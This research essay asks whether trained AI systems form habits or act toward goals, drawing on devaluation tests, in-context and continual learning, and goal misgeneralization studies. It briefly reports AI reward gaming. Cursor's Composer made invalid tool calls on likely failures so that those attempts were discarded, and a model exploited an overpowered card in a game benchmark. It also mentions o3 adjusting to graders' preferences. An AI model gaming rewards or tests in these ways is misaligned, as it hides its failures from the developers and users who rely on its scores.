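We can still look for habit formation during training. Developers save copies of a network as it trains, so an experimenter could give the same devaluation test to an early copy and a late one. The closest existing results show the opposite trend from Adams's rats, though a network that starts with random weights has no goal-directed control to lose at first. The Sokoban networks learned to plan with more training, and the late version of o3 adjusted to graders' preferences far more than the early version.

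AlphaZero's training is more like habit formation. Its network learns to favor the moves its search found, much as the habit controller in Miller and colleagues' theory copies the goal-directed controller.

Experimenters can run a devaluation test on a model with fixed weights, and in one respect the test is cleaner than it is with animals. During an extinction test, a rat still learns that pellets have stopped coming. A model with fixed weights can learn this only from its context, which the experimenter can reset before every trial. The experimenter can also test the same model with and without the information that an outcome has become worthless, instead of comparing two groups of animals.

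### Byrnes's argument about copying a learner

A model could still change with practice if it learned from its context as an animal learns from experience. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation can't teach a model to do this in any open-ended way. The argument uses the example of a deep Q-network learning Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks:

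1. The Q-network starts with random weights and improves over a million iterations. Its learning rule changes the weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. Someone trains a transformer to predict the Q-network's moves throughout this process, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play.
3. The transformer may play as well as the Q-network did at some stage. But if it had learned to learn, it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it used strategies that the Q-network had never shown it.
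4. To do so with fixed weights, it would have to reproduce in its activity what millions of updates do to the Q-network's weights.
5. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would discover the Q-network's learning rule and run it. Training a transformer finds only the closest match among the things a transformer can compute.
6. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out. Anyone who does that is running the learning algorithm itself, so imitation is no longer doing the work.

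Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A model can imitate someone who knows no category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) or someone who has studied it for a month. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to years spent building a field absent from its training data. Byrnes presents this as a narrow point and doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or can't become superintelligent.

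The fourth step depends on how much a transformer can compute in sequence. If it has 100 layers and each could carry out one update, a single pass through the network could carry out 100 updates, and a million updates would take 10,000 passes. Between passes, only the chosen token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry about 170,000 bits. A Q-network with a million 16-bit weights contains 16 million bits. The comparison is rough, because upper layers can also read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, and a useful summary of what a network has learned may be much shorter than its weights.

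### Can a frozen model learn from its context?

One reply to Byrnes relies on the conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the evidence well. If the approximation is good, a model's capacity and the length of its context might be the only important limits on what it can learn this way. Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference can only do as well as the hypotheses it starts with.

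Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a slot machine, that it pays on 60% of pulls or on 20%, and thinks them equally likely. The machine actually pays on every second pull. Each pair of one win and one loss multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5, so after 20 pulls the odds are about 58 to 1. The learner is now confident in the 60% hypothesis but still can't predict the next pull. It could have predicted every pull if it had also considered that wins and losses might alternate. Pretraining gives a language model a vast range of hypotheses, and the disagreement is over whether any of them come close enough to a truly new idea.

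Another reply is that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it later. Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicted that the model couldn't build on the subject, because each concept depends on several others and the model would have to make sense of them all again for every token it wrote. It would have to do the same with any notes it had written. The person who proposed notes agreed that the models of the time would fail, but thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Neither prediction had been tested when they discussed it.

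Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried something very close to Byrnes's Breakout example in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded reinforcement learning agents from the start of training until the agents had mastered their tasks. They then trained a transformer on these records by behavior cloning, giving it a history of observations, actions and rewards that spanned several episodes. Because the recorded agents improve, the transformer can predict their actions well only if it accounts for the improvement.

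In a task called Dark Room, an agent has 20 moves per episode to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid, and the goal stays in the same place across episodes. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved over successive episodes, faster than the algorithm whose records it was trained on. It needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. A transformer trained only on the play of expert agents mostly failed to improve, since its training data had no examples of an agent searching for a goal.

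Critics pointed out that a simple rule would produce the same improvement. The agent could wander until it gets a reward, and then always go straight back to that square, which is never more than eight moves from the center. The tasks differ only in which of the 81 squares holds the goal, so the transformer needn't have learned a general learning algorithm.

Another experiment is harder to dismiss. In a slot-machine task with ten arms, the odd-numbered arms usually paid best in training and the even-numbered arms usually paid best in the test. The transformer still did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied. But that algorithm only has to store 20 numbers, the count of tries and the count of payouts for each arm. This makes it much easier to copy than an algorithm that changes a million weights.

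*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer block can carry out two standard learning rules in its activity. One is SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Liang and Lai also trained transformers to imitate these rules, and the trained models performed well on small, randomly generated problems that were not in their training data. At least some in-context learning can therefore be reinforcement learning in the technical sense. It is still an open question whether this learning can continue for millions of steps, with each discovery building on the last.

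Byrnes has suggested cutting off the records before the original agent finishes improving, then testing whether the transformer surpasses everything in them. If it did, it would have learned something about how to improve, not just how good players play.

### Writing the context into the weights

Other researchers have looked for quick ways to change the weights themselves. In context distillation, developers train a copy of a model to answer questions without a document as the original answers them with the document in its context. This can take a long time for each document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead trained a second network to read a document once and produce the change in weights directly. For each weight matrix $W$ that it alters, the new matrix is

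$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices known as a LoRA adapter. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 20 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains only 96,000.

In the first test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in a document of irrelevant text, without seeing the document. The second network had trained on documents of at most 256 tokens, but recall remained almost perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what the model could read at once. On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, the altered model scored 82.5% as well as the original did with the passage in front of it. Producing the change took less than a second.

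*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to a much larger model, with 284 billion parameters. After absorbing documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted the next token in them 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than before.

Byrnes called this line of work "cool" but didn't count it as real continual learning, which he thinks has to produce new ways of thinking as well as store information. Doc-to-LoRA's training objective supports this distinction, because its second network learns to reproduce what the model would say with the document in its context. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context, the adapter has no better answers to learn from.

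Repeated updates might avoid this problem. A model whose weights had been updated on the first chapter could read the second without having to work everything out from the beginning. Charakorn and colleagues don't test this, because their method processes each part of a long document separately and then combines the results.

### Are the weights habits and the context goals?

These experiments also bear on the idea that a model's weights may be its habits and its context its goal-directed system, which would preserve the comparison with animals. The weights change slowly and then stay fixed, while the context changes immediately and can contain instructions and new information. This idea would explain why a model asked to use British spelling might write "colour" for a while and then drift back to "color".

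If the proposal is right, behavior that a model learned in training should continue after its outcome becomes worthless, while behavior it learned from the context should adjust. Longer training should reduce the context's influence. Clearing the context should leave only the trained behavior, much as certain brain damage leaves a rat with only its habits.

But the weights also contain most of a model's knowledge about consequences. In the earlier example of an agent that writes a report nobody will read, the context supplies the fact that the reader has left, while the weights supply the knowledge that an unread report is useless and the ability to connect the two. Rats also store what they know about levers and pellets in lasting connections between neurons, and goal-directed control depends on that knowledge. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about graders only by training its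 weights, and the model then acted on those beliefs in new situations.

Context distillation causes a further problem for the proposal. Suppose that a model stops writing the report when the news is in its context, and that developers then distill the news into its weights. If the distillation works, the model behaves as it did before, although the proposal would now classify that behavior as a habit. In a simplified transformer layer, the difference between the two is only a matter of how we write the equation:

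$$Wq+\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)=\left(W+\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\right)q$$

Here $q$ is the layer's query, and each earlier token $i$ has a label $k_i$ and a content $v_i$. The left side describes the layer looking up earlier text, while the right side treats that text as a temporary addition to the weights. The equation isn't exact for ordinary transformers, which compare labels in a more complicated way.

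The context can also produce repetition. Suppose a predictor starts by assigning equal probability to every possible frequency of an action. After the action occurs $n$ times in a row, the predictor gives it a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ next time, which is 0.92 after ten repetitions and 0.98 after fifty. If the predictor's predictions are also its actions, performing an action makes it more likely to be repeated, as in the value-free theory of habit. Laskin and colleagues observed something similar when they gave the transformer trained on experts a record of mediocre play. The transformer improved slightly, then continued at about the level of the record.

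Even a model that learns from reward in its context may adapt slowly. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, note that transformers inherit the flaws of the algorithms they imitate, including their gradual updates. A transformer that has learned to imitate Q-learning might therefore keep choosing a devalued action for some time, even though all of its learning takes place in context. Son and colleagues address this by having the transformer also predict the results of possible actions, so that it can compare them before it acts. Learning stored in either the weights or the context can support habitual or goal-directed control, depending on how the model uses it.

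### Deployed systems in late 2026

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says most current AI systems lack it. Many developers try to make up for this with memory files, notes that the surrounding software saves and adds to later contexts. A model can then recall a user's preferences, or a mistake it made last week, without any change to its weights.

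Notes help only if the model writes good ones and acts on them. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested this with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game. Models played the same part of the game up to 30 times. Only the last 20% of playthroughs counted, so the models were free to experiment before then, and the instructions encouraged them to take notes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement, and all scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21.

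The models also kept returning to the same strategies. Of the 32 broad types of deck players can build, a single type accounted for 50% to 100% of each model's practice games. This resembles habit, but a model may repeat a strategy because it hasn't learned that others could be better. A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised scores by 2 to 3.5 points, and a more detailed guide later helped more, so the models could evidently use someone else's lessons better than their own.

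Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. A perfect score doesn't show whether the model improved with practice or played well from the start.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, provides better evidence that experience within a task can help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than a typical successful human player on 96% of levels. The model ran with software that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. According to Willison, it scored 99.9% with this software and 62.7% with the standard version. Much of its success therefore depended on keeping information from earlier steps.

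ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* also found that agents improved steadily when they worked on realistic tasks for a long time. Average performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and learning speed doubled about every three months across generations of models. *EdgeBench* uses tasks chosen for their informative feedback, which may partly explain why its results differ so much from those for the board game. A frozen model can improve with experience when the feedback is good, but it may not improve at an unfamiliar game.

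Some companies also update a model's weights after release. The coding company Cursor does this for Composer, a model that edits programs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with users, turns the users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and checks it for regressions. A new version can be ready every five hours. In one comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' programs, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

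Cursor uses a similar method for Tab, which suggests code as people type. Cursor says the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that retraining produced a version that made 21% fewer suggestions but had a 28% higher acceptance rate. It reported that each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

These are the closest examples here to a deployed language model that keeps learning. The weights still stay fixed between updates, so the learner is the series of versions rather than the copy that helps one programmer. Such a series could form habits, because each version inherits the behavior that earned rewards in the last. Composer once learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those attempts instead of penalizing them. Cursor stopped this by counting the discarded attempts as failures. This correction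 came through retraining, so it doesn't show whether the behavior was a habit.

### Agents that keep learning

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a robot or game-playing program, can keep learning for as long as it operates, so its weights change with practice as an animal's brain does. But continued learning doesn't guarantee habit formation in the psychologists' sense. An agent that has only ever relied on cached values would fail a devaluation test from the start. To become habitual, it would first need some goal-directed control, as in Daw and colleagues' model with two controllers.

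Continual training also causes loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates this by training networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of image. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about as well as a much simpler linear network performed.

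One cause is that units can become inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every example, the unit contributes nothing, and the learning rule can't adjust the weights leading into it. The 2023 paper proposes continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights. This preserved the networks' ability to learn in the image tasks and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment.

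*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the same problem in deep Q-networks and in Rainbow, an improved version. Replacing the usual units with ones that respond to both positive and negative inputs helped, because at least one half of each unit then remains active. The change didn't prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on their own latest experience also lose plasticity when their environment changes. Several remedies developed for other kinds of training failed, and some made matters worse, but methods that regenerate parts of the network helped consistently.

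Loss of plasticity differs from habit formation, although both make a learner less flexible after long training. A rat with a habit can still learn, and can even lose the habit, while a network that has lost plasticity has trouble learning anything new, including new habits. Catastrophic forgetting also differs from habit formation, because an animal with a habit keeps performing the old behavior, which an agent that has forgotten its old skills can't do.

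Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update its approximations. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. If he is right, an experimenter could give one artificial agent repeated devaluation tests over a long period of learning, much as Adams tested groups of rats at different stages of practice.

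## What devaluation and planning tests show when run on machines

Nobody appears to have published a version of Adams's experiment on a trained language model. Most related tests use the two-step task, which is easy to present as text but measures planning rather than habit. Other evidence comes from agents and models that keep doing what worked in training after it no longer makes sense.

### Language models on the two-step task

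In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the task to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in 200 simulations of 20 rounds each. After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of spaceship if it had found treasure and more likely to repeat it if it had found junk. A player who uses a model of the task does the same, and Binz and Schulz conclude that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach. But GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to think.

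The wording gave GPT-3 an easier way to produce this pattern. GPT-3 chose between a spaceship to planet X and a spaceship to planet Y, so each option named the planet that ship usually reached. A player could name the planet it just visited if it found treasure there, and the other planet if it didn't. After a rare transition, this player would switch ships if it found treasure and keep the same ship if it found junk, without knowing how often ships go to the wrong planet.

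In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the two-step task and six other experiments to 35 language models. Larger models scored higher on an index of model-based choice, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. In five models, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the index by 65% on average, and prompting the model to step back and identify the key principles raised it by 119%. These models are now several generations old, but if a few added sentences can double a model's score, the score doesn't measure a fixed property of its weights.

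Demircan, Saanum and colleagues found signs of cached values in Llama 3 70B (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2024). In their simplified version of the task, the model chose left or right twice, and only its second choice earned a reward. Q-learning fitted the model's behavior better than an algorithm that considers only immediate reward, and much better than one that repeats earlier choices. The team also found a feature in the model's activity that partly tracked the errors Q-learning uses to correct its values (r = 0.58). Switching this feature off made the model perform worse.

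A network trained to predict text had therefore learned to do something like cached-value learning in its activity, with no change to its weights. But in this version of the task, a given choice always led to the same place. Without rare transitions, a planner would have made many of the same choices as a Q-learner, and Demircan and colleagues didn't fit a planning algorithm for comparison.

### How the two-step task can mislead

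A habit can look like planning in this task, even with rare transitions. Akam, Costa and Dayan explained how in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). If a player treats the last trip's planet and result as part of the present situation, two planets and two possible results make four situations, and the player can learn a separate response to each. The table shows which ship three kinds of player tend to choose after a trip on ship A, which usually flies to the red planet.

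| Result of the last trip | Cached values | Planning with a model | Four learned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red planet (common), treasure | A | A | A |
| Red planet (common), nothing | B | B | B |
| Purple planet (rare), treasure | A | B | B |
| Purple planet (rare), nothing | B | A | A |

Model-free learning can find these four responses if a planet that has just given treasure tends to keep giving it. Once the player has learned them, it never needs to predict where a ship will go. Ji-An and Mattar's results suggest that the recurrent network described earlier used a related shortcut. A language model could easily do the same, because its context always includes the record of its last trip. Outcome devaluation could identify such a player, because the player would keep choosing ships in the same way after treasure became worthless.

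Conversely, people who plan with a wrong model of the task can seem to rely partly on cached values, as Feher da Silva and Hare showed in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). For example, a player might believe that once a ship has flown to the purple planet, it will keep flying there. If ship A makes a rare transition to purple and finds treasure, this player takes A again, as a cached-value player would, but because they expect A to return to purple.

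When Feher da Silva and Hare explained the task more carefully, using stories that gave a reason for each of its features, people behaved almost entirely like planners. Earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how much adults rely on cached values. The prompts in *CogBench* may similarly have helped the models understand the task rather than made them plan more.

Examining a model's activity avoids some of these problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on the activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it navigated by choosing among four moves. One probe predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned in writing and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But longer sequences of moves were easier to predict before the reasoning than after it. Reasoning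 in writing seems to focus the model's activity on its next move. A probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model uses this information, or that it would abandon its route if the destination lost its value.

### A model trained to predict people

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its training data contained more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. When Centaur played the two-step task by itself, some of its runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and some mixed, as people's do.

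Centaur also predicted people's choices in a magic-carpet version of the task that was not in its training data. Its average loss was 0.51 nats per choice, compared with 0.63 for the original Llama and 0.61 for a standard model that mixes cached values with planning. Random guessing between two options gives 0.69. These losses mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 60% to the choice a person made, compared with 53% for Llama and 54% for the standard model.

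These results show that one set of weights can reproduce both patterns of choice, but Centaur could do this without having habits or plans itself, by learning what each kind of player tends to do after each kind of trip.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating human-like behavior as evidence of human-like mechanisms. They gave five general-purpose models information about the task's rewards and estimated how well each predicted choices. The estimated losses ranged from about 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek R1, close to Centaur's, although none of these models had Centaur's training on psychology experiments.

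However, the comparison may be unfair to Centaur. The team had to estimate probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times. The models could also retrieve information about the current trial's reward, which a player learns only after choosing. When the researchers removed this information, the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing.

Da Pelo and colleagues also do not credit Centaur with model-based control, because it has no explicit mechanism for combining transition probabilities with the values of states. The Sokoban networks were not designed with such a mechanism either, yet researchers found plans in their activity. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's activity in the same way to settle whether it uses model-based control.

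Other critics suspect that Centaur ignores the task and continues patterns in people's choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four other tasks with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than specialized cognitive models did. On two of the four tasks, it beat those models even when its input contained only the earlier choices.

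Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this suspicion more widely in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using eight smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models lost only 16% of what they had learned when the instructions were missing. But when vague placeholders replaced what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models did slightly worse than chance. Such models evidently use outcomes but make little use of instructions. If an experimenter announced in the instructions that an outcome had lost its value, a model like this might keep responding as before because it had learned to disregard instructions, even if its behavior was not habitual.

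Predicting somebody's next choice is also easier than making a series of choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play two slot machines by itself. One paid on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. On average Centaur shifted only weakly to the better machine, and in some runs it never shifted. The original Llama adapted more clearly, although it was worse at predicting people's choices. Centaur also made far more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the correct way to sort cards changes without warning. Many of these errors came from sticking to the old rule.

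Centaur's failure to adapt after the swap is the most habit-like behavior in these studies, but cached values don't explain it well. Centaur kept receiving feedback after the swap, so a cached-value learner would have adapted. Namazova and colleagues' comparison learner corrects half of its error after each pull. If a machine's payout drops from 80% to 20%, this learner's estimate falls on average to about 22% after five pulls.

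The runs in which Centaur never switched look more like value-free learning. It probably didn't switch because it learned to predict people, who usually repeat their last choice. When it plays alone, its predictions become its actions, so each repetition makes the next one more likely. Namazova and colleagues make a similar point with a simple model that only repeats itself. It predicts an adaptive player fairly well but can't adapt when it plays.

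### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported a well-known error of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a model-free agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When they moved it, the agent still ran and jumped skillfully to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way.

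The agent may run to the right out of habit, because doing so always earned a reward. Or it may have the goal of reaching the end of the level, and be successfully pursuing that outcome. Training gave it no reason to prefer the coin to the end, because reaching one meant reaching the other. The agent may instead fail to recognize the coin in an unusual place, or mistake it for an obstacle.

Moving the coin can't distinguish between these explanations. It doesn't make any outcome less valuable, but only changes which actions lead to the coin. Other changes would be more informative:

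- **If the agent wants to reach the end**, it should take a detour when something new blocks the usual way. It should also stop trying once it has learned elsewhere that reaching the end is now harmful.
- **If it runs out of habit**, it should keep running right even when the end of the level is on the left.
- **If it misreads the screen**, a probe of its activity should have trouble locating a coin in the middle of a level.

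The agent's behavior also depended on how varied its training was. Moving the coin in as few as 2% of training levels made the agent much better at going to it. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward, so even a small incentive was enough to separate the two goals.

Another of their games comes closer to devaluation. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. This looks like a habit, but the agent might have come to value keys for themselves, in which case the spare keys hadn't lost any value to the agent.

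### Answering the familiar puzzle

Language models can make a similar mistake when someone alters a well-known puzzle. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people say 10. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* reports that GPT-3 still answered 10 cents when the altered question said that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which makes no sense.

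Later models made subtler errors of this kind. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered difficult mathematics problems so that the usual method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers concluded that models sometimes apply a method they know without checking that it fits. Both models date from around the beginning of 2025, and AI has since improved so quickly at mathematics that these figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

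As with the coin, there are several possible explanations. Familiar wording may trigger a familiar answer, which would be close to a habit. A model that has only been pretrained may be continuing the text in the usual way, without the goal of answering correctly. Or the model may have misread the question, perhaps by treating the change as a typing error. That is often sensible, because people make typing errors far more often than they ask trick questions.

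An experimenter could check for misreading by telling the model that the wording is deliberate and asking it to restate the question before answering. If the model restates the question accurately but still gives the original puzzle's answer, it probably didn't misread. This still wouldn't be a failed devaluation test, because a correct answer is worth as much as before. Altering the puzzle only stops the familiar method from producing a correct answer, so it resembles contingency degradation, in which the pellet keeps its value but no longer depends on the lever.

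### A design for a devaluation experiment

The most complete plan for devaluing an outcome for a trained agent comes from psychiatry, in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026), which uses compulsive behavior as an example. In one experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless more often than healthy people did. They may have weak goal-directed control, with a poor memory of which response earns which outcome, or excess habit, with links between cues and responses strong enough to override what they know.

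Schulz and Scheuber propose to find out which of these explanations describes a trained agent. They haven't yet run the experiment, which would go as follows:

1. The agent earns rewards for its responses to various cues. It learns from the consequences of its own actions, and nothing in its input describes a habit.
2. One copy of the agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length.
3. The experimenters make one outcome worthless. They can do this silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or they can announce it to the agent.
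4. They test both copies without feedback, as in an extinction test.
5. They check whether each copy knows which outcome each response used to earn.
6. They silence the pathway that links cues to responses and test the agents again.
7. They give a "told copy" a description of the training in words, without training it, and put it through the same behavioral tests.

The two explanations lead to different results for an agent that keeps responding after devaluation:

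| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Its knowledge of which response earns what | Impaired | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the pathway from cues to responses | It still responds for the worthless outcome | It becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again |

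The told copy, which gets a description of the training instead of the training itself, is needed as a control because a language model trained on textbook accounts of overtrained rats could act like one. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the result might be an extrapolation from text. If it behaves differently, and has shown on another task that it can use such descriptions, then training did something that the description couldn't.

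Research on people also suggests that being told about an experience can affect them differently from going through it. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, watching someone else receive them or being told to expect them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could consciously see it, but when it appeared too briefly for that, those who had only been told no longer reacted.

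In an earlier study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber used this study to demonstrate the problem of extrapolation. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and the answers matched the direction and size of both changes in GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 might therefore have given the answers its training text made likely, without being in any state resembling anxiety.

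For the same reason, Schulz and Scheuber would have other models predict the devaluation results. If those models predict that only the agent with long training will keep responding, that outcome won't count as evidence for excess habit. Silencing a pathway is more informative because it changes the agent's network but not its input, so extrapolation from the input can't explain any difference.

Devaluing an outcome silently takes more care than the plan suggests. An agent with fixed weights would never learn that the reward had changed, and letting it keep practicing the response with the new reward would weaken even a habit. The agent would have to encounter the devalued outcome without making the response, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did.

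Such an experiment is feasible, because Schulz and Scheuber have already trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model in a study of learned helplessness. Both copies took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The study had no told copy, and neither did any other in their audit of 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Three of those studies compared rival explanations of a human condition, but the conditions were psychosis, depression and helplessness.

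The closest completed experiment on language models is probably by Højmark and colleagues, who changed models' beliefs about their graders without giving them practice in how to respond.

### Two agents with a habit pathway to silence

Experimenters can silence a pathway only if they can separate it from the rest of the agent. A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so it may have no distinct pathway for habits. Two designs for smaller agents do have separate parts.

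Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues describe one of them, called minimum description length control or MDL-C, in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022). It has a default policy $\pi_0$, which has to stay simple, and a control policy $\pi$, which can be more complex but pays a penalty for departing from the default. In simplified form, training tries to maximize

$$\text{reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\text{complexity of }\pi_0$$

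where $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much the two policies differ and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The default comes to reproduce whatever the control policy usually does, as far as a simple policy can. It therefore plays the part of habit.

To see what devaluation might do to such an agent, we can give it the rat's choice from the earlier example, with pressing the lever now worth 0 and grooming worth 0.1. For a fixed default, the best control policy follows the formula given earlier for post-training with a penalty, with the default as the starting policy and each action's value as its reward. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the odds of grooming over pressing are 7.4 times what they are under the default.

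| Default policy | Default probability of pressing | Probability of pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| After brief training | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| After long training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Silenced, so that both actions are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The agent has the same information in every row, so this is what excess habit would look like. An agent with weak goal-directed control might instead have no record that pressing leads to pellets. Learning that pellets were worthless then wouldn't lower the value it gave to pressing, so it would keep pressing even with the default turned off.

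The calculation assumes that the control policy can work out new values for its actions without more practice. If the control policy is a network that can only learn from past rewards, it will need retraining too. Having two policies lets the experimenter silence one, but it doesn't guarantee that either is goal-directed.

*Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), from researchers connected with the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes the other design. The agent acts on an "intention", an internal variable that guides its movements. Its habitual intention depends only on what it senses, while its goal-directed intention also depends on a specified goal. In a maze with two exits, an example agent trained for 400,000 steps could escape efficiently by habit alone. Random variation in its intention during the first few steps determined which exit it took.

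When both intentions are active, the agent averages them and gives more weight to the more precise one. For example, if −1 means left and +1 means right, a habit that favors left with a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1, and a goal that favors right with a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 4. The average is 0.6, so the agent goes right. If practice reduces the habit's variance to 0.05, its weight rises to 20 and the average becomes −0.67. The agent then goes left, even though its goal is on the right. An experimenter could remove the habit's influence by leaving it out of the average.

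Daw and colleagues' proposal similarly gives control to whichever system is less uncertain. Both MDL-C and the OIST agent would be good subjects for Schulz and Scheuber's experiment, but their designers built the division between habits and goals into them. Testing them could show the effects of such a division, but not whether a language model develops one during training.

### What each answer predicts

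The expected results of these tests differ depending on whether trained systems are habitual, can be either habitual or goal-directed, or are neither. The predictions in the table assume that the agent understands the task and knows that the outcome has lost its value. The last column extends Sutton's argument to experiments he hasn't discussed, and it applies best to a model that has only been pretrained.

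| Test | Trained systems are habitual | A network can be either | Neither category fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt announces that an outcome is worthless | The agent stops only if training covered such announcements | A goal-directed agent stops, and so may a habitual one that has learned to follow announcements | The model continues as people in similar texts would, which often means stopping |
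| The agent learns a fact, away from the task, that makes the outcome worthless in a way training never covered | It keeps working for the outcome until someone retrains it | Some networks stop at once, especially large ones with varied training | It behaves consistently only where existing text is a good guide |
| Copies train for different lengths of time before devaluation | None of them is sensitive to the change | Sensitivity may rise or fall, depending on whether training rewards adjusting to changes | Further pretraining improves imitation without creating goals or habits |
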